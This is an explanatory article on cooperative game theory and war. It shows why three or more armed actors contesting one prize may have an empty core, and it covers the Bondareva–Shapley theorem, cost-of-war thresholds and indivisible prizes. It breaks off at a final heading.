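# Empty cores: why three or more armed actors may have no stable way to divide a single prize

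## What does it mean that three armed rivals have no stable division?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of actors can gain by acting together and how they might divide the gains. A central concept is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away and acting for itself. The core is empty when no such division exists, as when three armed actors contest a single prize and any two of them can defeat the third with little loss. This case matters for the study of war because the standard model of bargaining before a war has only two sides.

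Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey of theories of why states fight, describe three countries with equal power and equal resources. Any two can defeat the third with relatively small losses and can expect to end up with almost everything. Any treaty that divides all the resources among the three gives at least one country a third or more. The other two can refuse to sign, defeat that country and split what remains. The two survivors can then reach a balanced agreement that neither wants to break. If fighting destroys a tenth of the total, for instance, two countries that would have had a third each under an equal treaty have 45% of the original total each after the war. Under every other treaty, too, some pair can gain by fighting, a situation that Jackson and Morelli identify in a footnote as an empty core.

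### Coalitions, worth and the core

An *actor* is anyone who can fight and can join with others. The *prize* is what the actors contest, and its total value is 1. An *allocation* lists each actor's share. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives half the prize to actor 1, half to actor 2 and nothing to actor 3. A *coalition* is any group of actors that can act together, including one actor alone or all three. The *worth* of a coalition is what its members can secure for themselves by acting together, after subtracting losses from fighting. A coalition *blocks* an allocation when its members can all get more by rejecting it and acting together. The *core* is the set of allocations that no coalition can block.

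In symbols, let N stand for the set of all the actors, S for any coalition and v(S) for its worth. Write x(S) for the sum of the shares that an allocation x gives to the members of S. Then S can block x whenever x(S) < v(S), because the members can take v(S), give each of themselves what x would have given, and still have something left to share out. An allocation is in the core when

- x(N) = v(N), so that the actors divide exactly what there is, and
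- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

*Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) gives the same two conditions for any number of actors and notes that sometimes no allocation meets them.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, points out that the single number v(S) leaves out the strategic choices that produce it, and that using it assumes the actors outside S cannot stop S from getting its worth. That assumption is reasonable when two armies face a third of the same size, but less so when the outsider could do great damage before losing. The version used here also assumes that coalition members can transfer value to one another one-for-one, as they could with money.

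These ideas are older than their use in the study of war. As Serrano recounts, the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881 described allocations that no group could upset, which he called "final settlements". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which game theorists usually treat as the start of their field, has a section on the three-person simple majority game. Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley explicitly defined the core in the 1950s, but which of them did so first is disputed. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) credits Gillies, while *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley* (Zhao, 2018) argues for Shapley.

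### The three-player majority game

Without the costs of fighting, the three-country example is the *three-player majority game*, in which any two of three actors can take the whole prize. One actor alone has a worth of 0, while any pair, or all three together, has a worth of 1. Serrano presents the game as a vote that two players can win against the third, but the worths are the same for three armies.

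Suppose actors 1 and 2 have agreed to share the prize equally and leave actor 3 with nothing. Actor 3 can then offer actor 2 more than half, and the table shows what may happen next.

| Current allocation | Who rejects it | New allocation | What the two movers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Actors 2 and 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | Actor 2 goes from 0.5 to 0.6, actor 3 from 0 to 0.4 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.4) | Actors 1 and 3 | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | Actor 1 goes from 0 to 0.4, actor 3 from 0.4 to 0.6 |
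| (0.4, 0, 0.6) | Actors 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Actor 1 goes from 0.4 to 0.5, actor 2 from 0 to 0.5 |

After three moves, each of which benefits both of the actors who make it, the division is back where it began. Each actor's preferences are consistent, since each wants a larger share. The cycle arises because a different pair compares the divisions each time. In Aumann's general definition, one allocation dominates another when some coalition prefers it and can achieve its own part of it. He notes that this relation is usually not transitive, so a chain of improvements need not lead to any particular division.

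In the first move, actor 3 has to offer actor 2 more than half, because an even split would leave actor 2 with the same 0.5 it already has under (0.5, 0.5, 0) and no reason to change partners. Actor 3 still gains from taking the smaller share, since its alternative is nothing. Jackson and Morelli let their two attackers divide the spoils evenly, which is enough to break a treaty of equal thirds but not this one.

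A cycle among three particular allocations does not show that every allocation has the same weakness. A short proof does. If an allocation were in the core, each pair would have to hold at least what it could take by force:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Adding the three conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, because each share appears in two of them. The shares must therefore total at least 1.5, but the prize is worth only 1, so no allocation can satisfy all three pairs. This is true however finely the actors can divide the prize, and it remains true if fighting causes small losses. If each pair could secure only 0.9, the shares would still have to total at least 1.35. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Shapley separately extended this reasoning into a general test of whether a stable division exists for any number of actors.

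### Why two actors do not have this problem

When only two actors contest the prize and both would suffer losses in a war, there is always a division that both prefer to fighting. Much current work on war starts from this fact. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) describes the modern paradigm as the view that war is a failure of bargaining. On this view, the puzzle is why countries waste resources in a war when they could agree on its likely outcome beforehand.

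*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the best-known statement of the argument. States A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything otherwise. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, both greater than zero. A therefore expects p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers the settlement to war if x is greater than p − c_A, and B prefers it if x is less than p + c_B. Both states therefore prefer any x between those limits to war. Political scientists call this interval the *bargaining range*, and its width is c_A + c_B as long as both limits lie between 0 and 1.

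In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost, so any split that gives each between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. For states, the result requires that there is a true probability of victory and both know that there is, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely enough to land inside the range.

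The same model can be described in terms of the core. A alone is worth p − c_A, B alone is worth 1 − p − c_B, and the two together are worth 1. The separate worths add up to less than the prize by the amount that a war would destroy, so the core is not empty. It consists of the bargaining range and its two end points.

War among three actors is also wasteful, but the waste does not make a settlement stable. Suppose that an attack by two on one destroys 0.1 of the prize, and that actors 1 and 2 plan to attack actor 3 and take 0.45 each. As Fearon's argument implies, all three would be better off with a peaceful division of (0.48, 0.48, 0.04). But actors 2 and 3 hold only 0.52 between them under that division. By attacking actor 1 they could secure 0.9, say 0.5 for actor 2 and 0.4 for actor 3, and both would gain. All three actors would prefer some settlement to any one of these wars, but under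 every settlement at least one pair would gain by attacking the third actor.

### A fifth cause of war

If two rational states always have a bargaining range but still go to war, something must keep them from finding or accepting a settlement within it. Fearon identifies three possibilities. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. They may face a commitment problem, in which one state would later have an incentive to break the agreement. Or the prize may be indivisible, so that no available settlement falls within the range. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing, because states can usually add money to a deal or link it to other issues.

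Jackson and Morelli keep all three causes and add two more. One is that a leader may stand to gain more from a war, relative to the risks, than the country as a whole does. Their paper *Political Bias and War* shows that if this bias is strong enough, it can prevent any transfer between the two countries from averting war. The other is that for every potential agreement, there may be some coalition that would block it.

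Coalition blocking is listed as a separate cause because it can remain when the other causes are absent. In the example of the three equal countries, no country has a secret, and all three know that any pair would win. They can divide the resources at any point, and their leaders may want exactly what their populations want. A court that enforced every signed treaty would not help, because two of the three would see that they would do better not to sign. Jackson and Morelli conclude that, with three or more countries, complete information, divisible outcomes and enforceable bargains are not enough to rule out war.

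Blocking and commitment problems are less separate than they look in a numbered list. If all three countries could bind themselves, before any talks began, never to join a pair against the third, no pair could gain by blocking a division, and stable divisions would exist. In that sense the difficulty is still a missing commitment, but it differs from the one that two states usually lack. Between two states, the worry is that one will accept a deal and break it later. Among three, two of them gain by refusing the deal now, and better enforcement of treaties gives them no reason to sign.

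Jackson and Morelli think the problem can also arise in wars that appear to have two sides, because each country contains many actors with different aims. They see the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as an example, since both sides consist of many constituencies and a lasting agreement has to be credible on behalf of all of them. Even if each constituency is rational, a country that has to combine their preferences may make inconsistent choices and so be difficult or impossible to bargain with.

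An empty core means that, whatever the agreement, some coalition could do better by breaking it. Serrano calls this "strong instability", but it does not imply that war will follow. Two actors who would gain by attacking the third may never join forces, because they must first agree on how to divide the gain and trust each other afterwards. If they do join forces, the third may give way without a battle. When it is certain to lose, conceding spares both sides the losses of fighting. This is Fearon's bargaining range again, with the pair as one side.

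Whether the threat of coalitions can make war unavoidable therefore depends on details beyond what each coalition is worth. Krainin's model in *Multilateral War Bargaining* has three players with complete information. The threat of war determines who allies with whom, but war never occurs. His assumptions guarantee that a stable outcome exists, so the model cannot show what happens when none does. Jackson and Morelli claim only that war is possible. They think the outcome among three or more countries depends on how the bargaining proceeds and on the relative power of the different coalitions, a subject they called relatively unexplored at the time.

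## How can one tell whether a stable division exists?

Adding up what each pair could take by force showed that the three-player majority game has no stable division. The same method works for any number of actors and any list of worths, as long as the sum covers every actor evenly. Bondareva and Shapley proved the converse, that a stable division exists if no such sum exceeds the prize.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

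In game theory, *balancing weights* are positive weights given to some of the possible coalitions so that, for every actor, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. With three actors, a weight of one half on each pair qualifies, because every actor belongs to two pairs. Airiau gives this example in *Cooperative Games Lecture 3*.

The weights are like a timetable. Each actor divides a year among the coalitions it belongs to, and a coalition that meets for half the year produces half its worth. If some timetable produces more in total than all the actors could get by staying together all year, no division of the prize can satisfy every coalition.

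In symbols, let λ_S be the weight on coalition S. The theorem is that the core is non-empty exactly when

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every set of balancing weights.

A game that meets this condition is *balanced*. The proof that a game with a nonempty core must be balanced is short. If an allocation x is in the core, every coalition receives at least its worth, so Σ λ_S v(S) is at most Σ λ_S x(S). In the second sum, each actor's share appears once for every coalition that includes that actor, multiplied by the coalition's weight. Those weights add up to 1 for each actor, so the second sum equals the total of all shares, v(N).

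The other direction, that balancedness guarantees a stable division, requires more mathematics to prove. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva derived the theorem from the duality of linear programming, while Shapley gave a short proof using convex cones. The duality argument starts from the problem of finding the smallest total payment that would give every coalition at least its worth. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) states this problem and its dual, which is to find the largest weighted sum of worths when no actor's weights exceed 1 in total. The two problems have the same answer, so a stable division exists whenever the largest weighted sum is no more than the prize. One can therefore settle the question with a single example, either a division that no coalition can block or a set of such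 weights for which the weighted sum exceeds the prize.

There are infinitely many sets of balancing weights, but *On the set of balanced games* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda, 2025) explains that it is enough to check the *minimal balanced collections*. These are balanced collections of coalitions that contain no smaller balanced collection. Each has only one set of weights, so only finitely many sets need checking. Any partition of the actors into separate camps is a minimal balanced collection with all its weights equal to 1.

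*Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games* (2018) lists one of these collections for two actors, five for three and 41 for four, leaving out the trivial collection that contains only the coalition of all the actors. The weights in a collection can differ. For example, one collection for four actors gives a weight of one third to each of the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and two thirds to {2, 3, 4}. All four coalitions win if actor 1 can win with any single ally but loses to the other three combined, as when the actors have strengths of 3, 2, 2 and 2 and the stronger side always wins. If every winning coalition can take a prize of 1, the weighted sum is 5/3, so there is no stable division.

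The list grows quickly with the number of actors, n. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, prove that for large n the number of collections is close to 2^(n² − n + 1)/n!, and they report a complete list only for up to seven actors. Checking every condition is therefore impractical with many unequal actors, but much easier with three.

### The conditions for three actors

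For three actors the theorem comes down to five inequalities of three kinds.

| Coalitions in the collection | Weight on each | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor alone | 1 | v(1) + v(2) + v(3) ≤ v(N) |
| One actor, and the other two together | 1 | v(1) + v(23) ≤ v(N), and likewise for v(2) + v(13) and v(3) + v(12) |
| The three pairs | ½ | v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2v(N) |

The one-against-two conditions restate Fearon's bargaining range, with the pair as one side and the remaining actor as the other. They hold whenever fighting is costly, so some division leaves both sides better off than a war between them. The condition on actors alone adds nothing if two actors can secure at least as much together as apart, because v(2) + v(3) is then no larger than v(23).

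The pair condition, that the worths of the three pairs add up to 2v(N) or less, is the only one with no counterpart in a dispute between two sides. Each actor belongs to two of the pairs, so the three pairs could not all fight one another in a single war, and the cost of any one war does not guarantee that the condition holds. Every two-sided dispute can therefore have a peaceful settlement even when no division is stable among all three actors.

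*Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) gives a small example with three actors. Each actor alone is worth 0, the pairs are worth 7, 6 and 5, and all three together are worth 8. Every one-against-two condition holds, since a pair and the remaining actor are worth at most 7 in total, which is less than 8. But the values of the three pairs add up to 18, which is more than twice the value of all three actors together (16), so the core is empty.

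Suppose the total rises to 9 while the pairs stay as they are. Now (4, 3, 2) gives each pair exactly its worth, and it is the only stable division. With a total above 9, more than one division is stable, and *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) gives a rule for choosing one. When lone actors are worth nothing, actor 1 starts with half of v(12) + v(13) − v(23), and the others start with the corresponding amounts. Here those shares are again 4, 3 and 2. The actors then divide the surplus equally, so a total of 10 gives each of them an extra third. The rule changes if one pair is worth more than the other two pairs combined, because the third actor's starting share would be negative. That actor then gets only what it could secure alone, and the strong pair shares the rest.

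### Worked derivations: how costly must a war be?

The pair condition implies a threshold for the fraction of the prize that war destroys. The figures below are calculated from the theorem and are not estimates from actual wars. They depend on three assumptions: actors care only about the share they expect to end up with, every war destroys the same fraction of the prize, and holding more of the prize does not make an actor stronger.

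Suppose three equal actors contest a prize of 1, and let w be the worth of any pair. The pair condition is 3w ≤ 2, so the core is empty when w exceeds 2/3. A quicker way to get this result is to test only the equal division, which gives each pair 2/3. This is enough because if any division among equal actors is stable, it remains stable when the shares are swapped around, and so does the average of all those versions, which is the equal division.

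If a pair is certain to win and the war destroys a fraction d of the prize, then w = 1 − d, and the core is empty whenever d is below 1/3. Even if a war would destroy 30% of the prize, every possible treaty would give some pair less than it could get by fighting.

With more actors, the threshold is lower, so a stable division exists in fewer cases. Let n be an odd number of equal actors, and suppose that any bare majority, (n + 1)/2 of them, can secure w and that larger coalitions short of the full group can secure no more. Equal shares give a bare majority (n + 1)/(2n) of the prize, and the core is empty when w is larger than that. The threshold is 3/5 for five actors and 4/7 for seven, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows. If the majority is certain to win, a stable division exists only if war would destroy at least 40% of the prize with five actors, or about 43% with seven. These percentages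 are the losers' combined shares under an equal division. Attackers profit when the war destroys less than they take from the losers, and in a larger group the losers make up a larger fraction of the actors.

Few attackers can be certain of winning, so the outcome also depends on how much stronger an alliance is than a single actor. Suppose that two of three equal actors defeat the third with probability q, which is at least 2/3, and that the winning side takes whatever the war leaves. A pair then expects q(1 − d), and the core is empty when

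q(1 − d) > 2/3.

If a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, then two of three equal armies beat the third with probability 2/3. No pair can expect more than 2/3 of the prize from fighting, however little the war destroys, and an equal division already gives each pair that much, so the core is never empty. The same holds for any number of actors of any strength, because they can divide the prize in proportion to strength. A coalition with 70% of the total strength then holds 70% of the prize in peace and would expect only 70% of what remains after a war.

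If fighting power grows with the square of numbers, as in the law that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed for forces able to concentrate their fire, two armies have four times the power of one. If the odds of winning match the ratio of power, the two armies' odds are 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, so q is 4/5 and the core is empty when d is below 1/6. The table also includes a steeper rule, with odds of 8 to 1, and the case where the two armies are certain to win.

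| Odds for two against one | Probability q | The core is empty when the war destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (strength adds) | 2/3 | never |
| 4 to 1 (square law) | 4/5 | less than 1/6 of the prize |
| 8 to 1 | 8/9 | less than 1/4 |
| Certain victory | 1 | less than 1/3 |

If two allies fighting together are only twice as strong as one actor, a stable division exists even if a war would destroy none of the prize. If they are more than twice as strong, no stable division exists when a war would destroy little enough of it. Small differences in destruction can change the result. At odds of 4 to 1 in the allies' favor, a stable division exists if a war would destroy 18% of the prize but not if it would destroy 15%, and governments can hardly forecast losses that closely.

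Adding equal actors threatens stability less under the square law than when a bare majority is sure to win, because three armies have a much smaller advantage over two than two have over one. The most tempting attack may then come from a coalition larger than a bare majority. With five actors, it is four against one. The four would win with probability 16/17 but hold only 4/5 of the prize under equal shares, so the core is empty when d is below 15%. With seven actors, the most tempting attack is five against two, and the limit is about 17.1%. The limit never exceeds about 17.2% for any number of equal actors.

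### When the winner takes everything

A simpler test applies when every coalition either wins the whole prize or gets nothing. A *veto actor* is one that belongs to every winning coalition. In an all-or-nothing game, the core is non-empty exactly when there is at least one veto actor. Bachrach and colleagues call this a folklore result, meaning specialists have long known it without crediting anyone in particular. They add that the core then consists of all divisions that share the whole prize among the veto actors.

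A stable division exists exactly when at least one actor has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without that actor. Suppose there is no veto actor. For any actor i, the others can win without i, so a stable division must give them the whole prize and leave i with nothing. This holds for every actor, but the shares cannot all be zero, so no division is stable. If there are veto actors, they can divide the whole prize among themselves. That division is stable because every winning coalition contains all of them and so already holds everything it could take.

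If three actors have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, and the stronger side always wins at no cost, any two can beat the third. Even the two weaker actors together beat the strongest by 6 to 4. There is no veto actor, and actor 1 has no secure share despite being the strongest. If the strengths are instead 6, 2 and 2, actor 1 beats the other two combined. It therefore belongs to every winning coalition, and the only stable division, (1, 0, 0), gives it the whole prize.

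A veto actor need not be able to win alone. Suppose the strengths are 5, 3 and 2, and seizing the prize takes a combined strength of at least 7. Actor 1 can win with either of the others, but they cannot win without it because their combined strength is only 5. The core is still (1, 0, 0). If actor 2 held a share of 0.2 in return for its help, actors 1 and 3 could join forces instead and divide that 0.2 between them. If the requirement rises to 8, actor 1 can no longer win with actor 3, so actors 1 and 2 both have a veto, and every split of the prize between them is stable. A stable division can therefore be extremely unequal, and a small change in the strength required to win can move a large share from one actor to another.

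The veto test applies only to all-or-nothing games. If a war among three equal actors destroys 40% of the prize, two allies can win only 0.6 of it, less than the two-thirds they hold together under equal shares. Equal shares are therefore stable, although nobody has a veto. Uncertainty about who will win has a similar effect. When the chance of victory is proportional to strength, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is a stable division for actors with strengths of 4, 3 and 3, and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is one for actors with strengths of 6, 2 and 2.

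### How far is a game from having a stable division?

Games with empty cores can differ greatly in how much larger the prize would have to be for a stable division to exist. Endriss's example needs only one more unit added to its 8, whereas the three-player majority game needs a prize 50% larger. Game theorists have several ways of measuring this gap.

*On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, the *least core*, which reduces the worth of every coalition by the same amount, ε, until some division satisfies them all. The divisions that work at the smallest such ε make up the least core. In the majority game, the holdings of the three pairs always add up to 2, so at least one pair must hold 2/3 or less, which is at least 1/3 short of what it could take. Equal shares leave every pair exactly 1/3 short, and no other division does as well.

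The same calculation for Endriss's example gives an ε of 2/3, or about 8% of the total, at the division (3⅔, 2⅔, 1⅔). ε can be read as the smallest penalty on breaking away that would make a division hold. The ε of 1/3 for the majority game matches the earlier threshold for wars that a pair is certain to win, because the loss from fighting acts as the penalty.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues propose a variant that lets the reductions differ between coalitions and minimizes the sum of their squares. In both of these examples it gives the same division as the least core, because only the pair condition fails, and that condition gives each pair equal weight. In their simulations with more players, the variant usually gives a single division rather than a range.

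Bachrach and colleagues measure the gap by the *cost of stability*, the smallest payment from an outsider that would make a stable division possible, on condition that all the actors stay together. For the majority game it is 1/2. This payment raises the total to 1.5, so each actor can receive 0.5 and each pair can hold the 1 that it could take by force. The payment is larger than the penalty of 1/3 because it has to reach all three actors. Raising every pair's holding by 1/3 means raising each of the three actors' shares by 1/6, for a total of 1/2.

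When a bare majority can take the prize, the subsidy needed for a stable division rises to 2/3 of the prize for five actors and 3/4 for seven, and it approaches the whole prize as the number of actors grows. Bachrach and colleagues also consider all-or-nothing games in which a coalition wins by reaching a set level of combined strength. They show that if no actor has a veto, the subsidy must be at least 1/n of the prize, where n is the number of actors.

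The subsidy can be larger than the prize when the actors have different possible partners. Bachrach and colleagues construct examples from finite geometry. The smallest has seven actors and seven winning trios, where any two trios share exactly one member and each actor belongs to three trios. A division is stable only if each trio's shares total at least 1. Adding these seven conditions counts every actor's share three times, so the shares must total at least 7/3, and the outsider must add at least 4/3 to a prize of 1. Their general upper limit on the subsidy needed is √n − 1 times the prize, for n actors in games where separate coalitions never lose by merging.

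All these figures assume that the outsider pays only while all three actors keep the peace. If two of them could attack the third and take the subsidy along with the prize, the subsidy would make the attack more profitable. The outsider must therefore be able to withhold the money once any of them starts a war.

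## Is this the same problem as a prize that cannot be divided?

In the three-player majority game, no division of the prize is stable, even though the actors can divide it as finely as they like. The instability therefore cannot come from indivisibility, which Fearon listed among the possible causes of war between two states. Lotteries and side payments can settle a dispute between two states over an indivisible prize. Among three actors, they do not settle the dispute if fighting does little damage, and they can upset an arrangement that was stable without them.

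### Indivisible stakes between two states

Suppose states A and B both claim a city that only one of them can hold. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a tenth of the city's value. If they fight, A expects 0.54 of the city's original value and B expects 0.36. Both would accept any division that gave A between 0.54 and 0.64, but the only peaceful outcomes give A everything or nothing, and whichever state gets nothing would rather fight.

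Several political scientists have explained real conflicts this way. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) recounts Ron Hassner's argument that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, which makes disputes over them harder to settle, and Monica Toft's explanation of ethnic violence by the indivisibility of territory. Stacie Goddard argues that territory comes to look indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims while bargaining.

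Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Where payment can't settle a dispute, rivals can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Fearon thinks domestic politics is usually the reason states fail to find such compromises. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable.

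Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate explanation for war. If A would win a war for the city with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, they could hold a lottery with the same odds instead. Both would be better off because they would avoid the destruction. The argument covers any way of settling a dispute that uses up or destroys resources, as long as both sides agree on the odds. It applies even to states that enjoy gambling, because the lottery offers them the same gamble without the losses.

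In Powell's account, the obstacle is that the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the city. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can still go to court. He therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. Jackson and Morelli repeat the lottery argument in a footnote but keep indivisibility on their list of causes.

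### Why a lottery does not settle a three-way dispute

Now suppose three actors claim the city, and any two of them can seize it from the third without loss. An equal lottery gives each a one-third chance of getting the city. Actors 1 and 2 can refuse the lottery, seize the city and toss a coin for it, which gives each a one-half chance.

Unequal odds do not help, because chances in a lottery add up just as shares of a divisible prize do. For actors who care only about their expected share, a lottery over the indivisible city is equivalent to the three-player majority game, and the earlier thresholds for costly wars also apply.

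Powell's argument still holds for any one war. If actors 1 and 2 are about to attack actor 3, who is certain to lose, a lottery that matches the odds of that war is a coin toss between actors 1 and 2. Tossing the coin instead of fighting avoids the destruction. But actor 3 can then offer actor 2 a 60% chance of the city in return for changing sides. Each possible war has its own odds, and no single lottery can match them all. Gallop (2016) argues more generally that the guarantee of an agreement all states prefer to war comes from modeling only two players.

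Even if a court enforced the lottery's result, actors 1 and 2 could still refuse to enter, just as they could refuse a treaty. Without a court, the result is harder to uphold than it is between two states, because the two losers together are stronger than the winner.

Taking turns fails for the same reason as the lottery. Three actors who rotate control each hold the city a third of the time, but two of them could exclude the other and each hold it half the time.

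Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, found the same difficulty in voting. He imagines a club with fifty football fans, fifty ballet lovers and one member who prefers musical comedy. The football fans and ballet lovers each like the musical only slightly more than the other group's choice. The musical beats either football or ballet in a vote, but a coin toss between those two beats the musical by 100 votes to 1. The coin toss loses to whichever of the two the remaining member prefers, and that option loses to the musical. Zeckhauser shows that, leaving indifference aside, if no option is the first choice of a majority, every lottery loses to some option or other lottery.

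He also shows when a compromise can survive. Suppose two people with opposite first choices rate each option from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). If their ratings of the compromise add up to more than 100, no lottery between their favorites is better for both.

For the city, the compromise might be a neutral administration that gives all three actors access. If each values this more than half as much as sole ownership, no two of them can hold a lottery for the city that both would prefer. This works because the actors can all benefit from the city at once, so their benefits add up to more than 1.5, the total that a stable division of the majority game would require. The compromise would still fail if two actors could share the city and both benefit more by keeping the third out.

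### When only one actor can own the prize

Without lotteries, payments or shared use, an indivisible prize can be more stable among three actors than a divisible one. The derivation below uses the earlier definition of blocking, under which a coalition blocks a division only if every member gains. It assumes that each actor cares only about whether it owns the prize, and that no actor can seize the prize alone.

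Suppose actor 1 owns the prize. Actors 2 and 3 can seize it, but only one of them can then own it, and the other still has nothing. A coalition that includes actor 1 cannot make actor 1 better off, because actor 1 already has the whole prize. No coalition can therefore make all its members better off. The same reasoning applies if actor 2 or actor 3 is the owner, so all three assignments are in the core. It also applies to any larger number of actors, because a coalition of two or more can give the prize to only one member.

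The Bondareva–Shapley condition would give the wrong answer here because it assumes that the members of a pair can divide the pair's worth of 1 between them. This pair can choose only (1, 0) or (0, 1).

A small amount of money is enough to undo the result. Suppose each actor has the same sum, m, which nobody can seize and which is worth less than the prize. Actor 1 owns the prize and tries to buy the loyalty of the other two for no more than m in total.

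- If actor 3 receives less than m, actor 2 can offer it slightly more for help in seizing the prize. Actor 2 keeps the prize, and its gain exceeds whatever actor 1 was paying it.
- If actor 3 receives all of m, actor 2 receives nothing. Actor 3 can then seize the prize with actor 2's help in return for a token payment.

If actors can seize the prize without loss, no owner is safe, however small m is. A lottery has the same effect, because actor 2 can offer actor 3 a small chance of the prize instead of money.

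A destructive war gives a less regular pattern. Suppose a pair is certain to win but war destroys 40% of the prize. Without money, every owner is still safe. If each actor has some money but less than 0.6, no owner is safe, because the two rivals can hire each other cheaply and the owner cannot afford to satisfy both. With at least 0.6, the owner can pay the others 0.3 each. The resulting division, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), is stable because every pair already has at least the 0.6 it could secure by fighting.

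| What the actors can do | Seizure destroys nothing | Seizure destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the prize to one owner, without payments or lotteries | Every assignment is stable | Every assignment is stable |
| Assign the prize to one owner, with money worth 0.1 each | Nothing is stable | Nothing is stable |
| Hold a lottery for the prize | Nothing is stable | An equal lottery is stable |
| Divide the prize freely | Nothing is stable | An equal division is stable |

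Lotteries can also create stability where none existed. Garratt and Qin (1996), in *Cores and Competitive Equilibria with Indivisibilities and Lotteries*, discuss an example by Shapley and Herbert Scarf in which three traders exchange houses. Any two can arrange a trade worth 2 to one of them and 1 to the other. The best that all three can do together is 2, 1 and 0, and there are three such allocations, each leaving a different trader with nothing. No allocation is stable, because the trader with nothing can always find a partner who also gains. An equal lottery over the three allocations gives everyone an average of 1. No pair can then make both members better off, because one of them can get at most 1.

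The pair in that example cannot use a lottery to even out its gains, while two actors who seize a single prize can. If the traders could pay each other, every pair would be worth 3, and so would all three together. This would be a majority game with a prize of 3, and its core would be empty.

### Allies who would help for nothing

A single owner is safe because the rule requires every member of a blocking coalition to gain. Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, compare this rule with a looser one, under which at least one member must gain and none may lose. Under the looser rule, actors 2 and 3 can block actor 1's ownership by giving the prize to actor 2, since actor 3 is no worse off. Some pair can do the same to any owner, so the core is empty again.

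Neither rule is satisfactory for every indivisible good. Zhang (2025) notes in *On the core of the Shapley-Scarf housing market model with full preferences* that in such markets the looser rule can leave no stable allocation, while the stricter rule always leaves at least one but may admit unreasonable ones. In the three-actor case, the stricter rule would let the prize go unowned, although any actor could take it without making anyone worse off. With divisible goods the choice of rule hardly matters because those who gain can pass a tiny amount to those who are indifferent, as Roth and Postlewaite point out.

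For war, the stricter rule is usually more realistic, because an ally that fights for nothing still loses soldiers and money. But an ally may care who owns the prize. Suppose actor 3 prefers actor 2 to actor 1 as the owner, actor 1 prefers actor 3 to actor 2, and actor 2 prefers actor 1 to actor 3. Then, whoever owns the prize, one of the other two wants to take it and the other is willing to help, so the core is empty even without any payment. If actors 2 and 3 each prefer actor 1 to the other as the owner, actor 1's ownership is stable.

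Allies who cannot divide a prize can also fight over it afterwards. Suppose two evenly matched allies seize the prize and then fight each other, and each war destroys 10% of what is left. Each ally can then expect 0.405 of the prize's original value (half of 0.9 × 0.9), which is more than the one-third each would expect from an equal lottery among all three actors. The second war acts as a lottery that destroys part of the prize but needs no enforcement, so the single-owner result holds only if the allies cannot or will not fight that war.

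*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three agents sharing the spoils of an authoritarian government. Two may form an alliance even though both foresee that they will turn on each other if they succeed. Two agents may also fight while the third stays out, so an owner may have to fear a lone attacker as well.

### Which debates about indivisibility still matter

When two states claim a holy city, it matters a great deal whether the city is indivisible by nature or only because of how people argue about it. If both states come to see it as divisible, a settlement becomes possible. Among three states, the same change of mind also lets any two divide the city without the third, so it can weaken the hold of an owner who was previously secure.

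Fearon's question about side payments also matters among three actors, where it applies to allies as well as enemies. He observes that nationalism has made territory harder for leaders to trade. This obstructs a settlement between opponents, and it may also obstruct a bargain between two states planning to seize territory from a third. Allies probably have something else to offer each other in all but a few cases, so the single-owner result is best read as a limiting case.

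Enforcement, which concerns Powell, similarly has two effects. Binding promises would let two states settle their dispute by lottery. Among three actors, if only allies can make such promises to each other, two can agree in advance how to share an indivisible prize, so they need not fight over it after defeating the third.

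## If no division is stable, what should one expect to happen?

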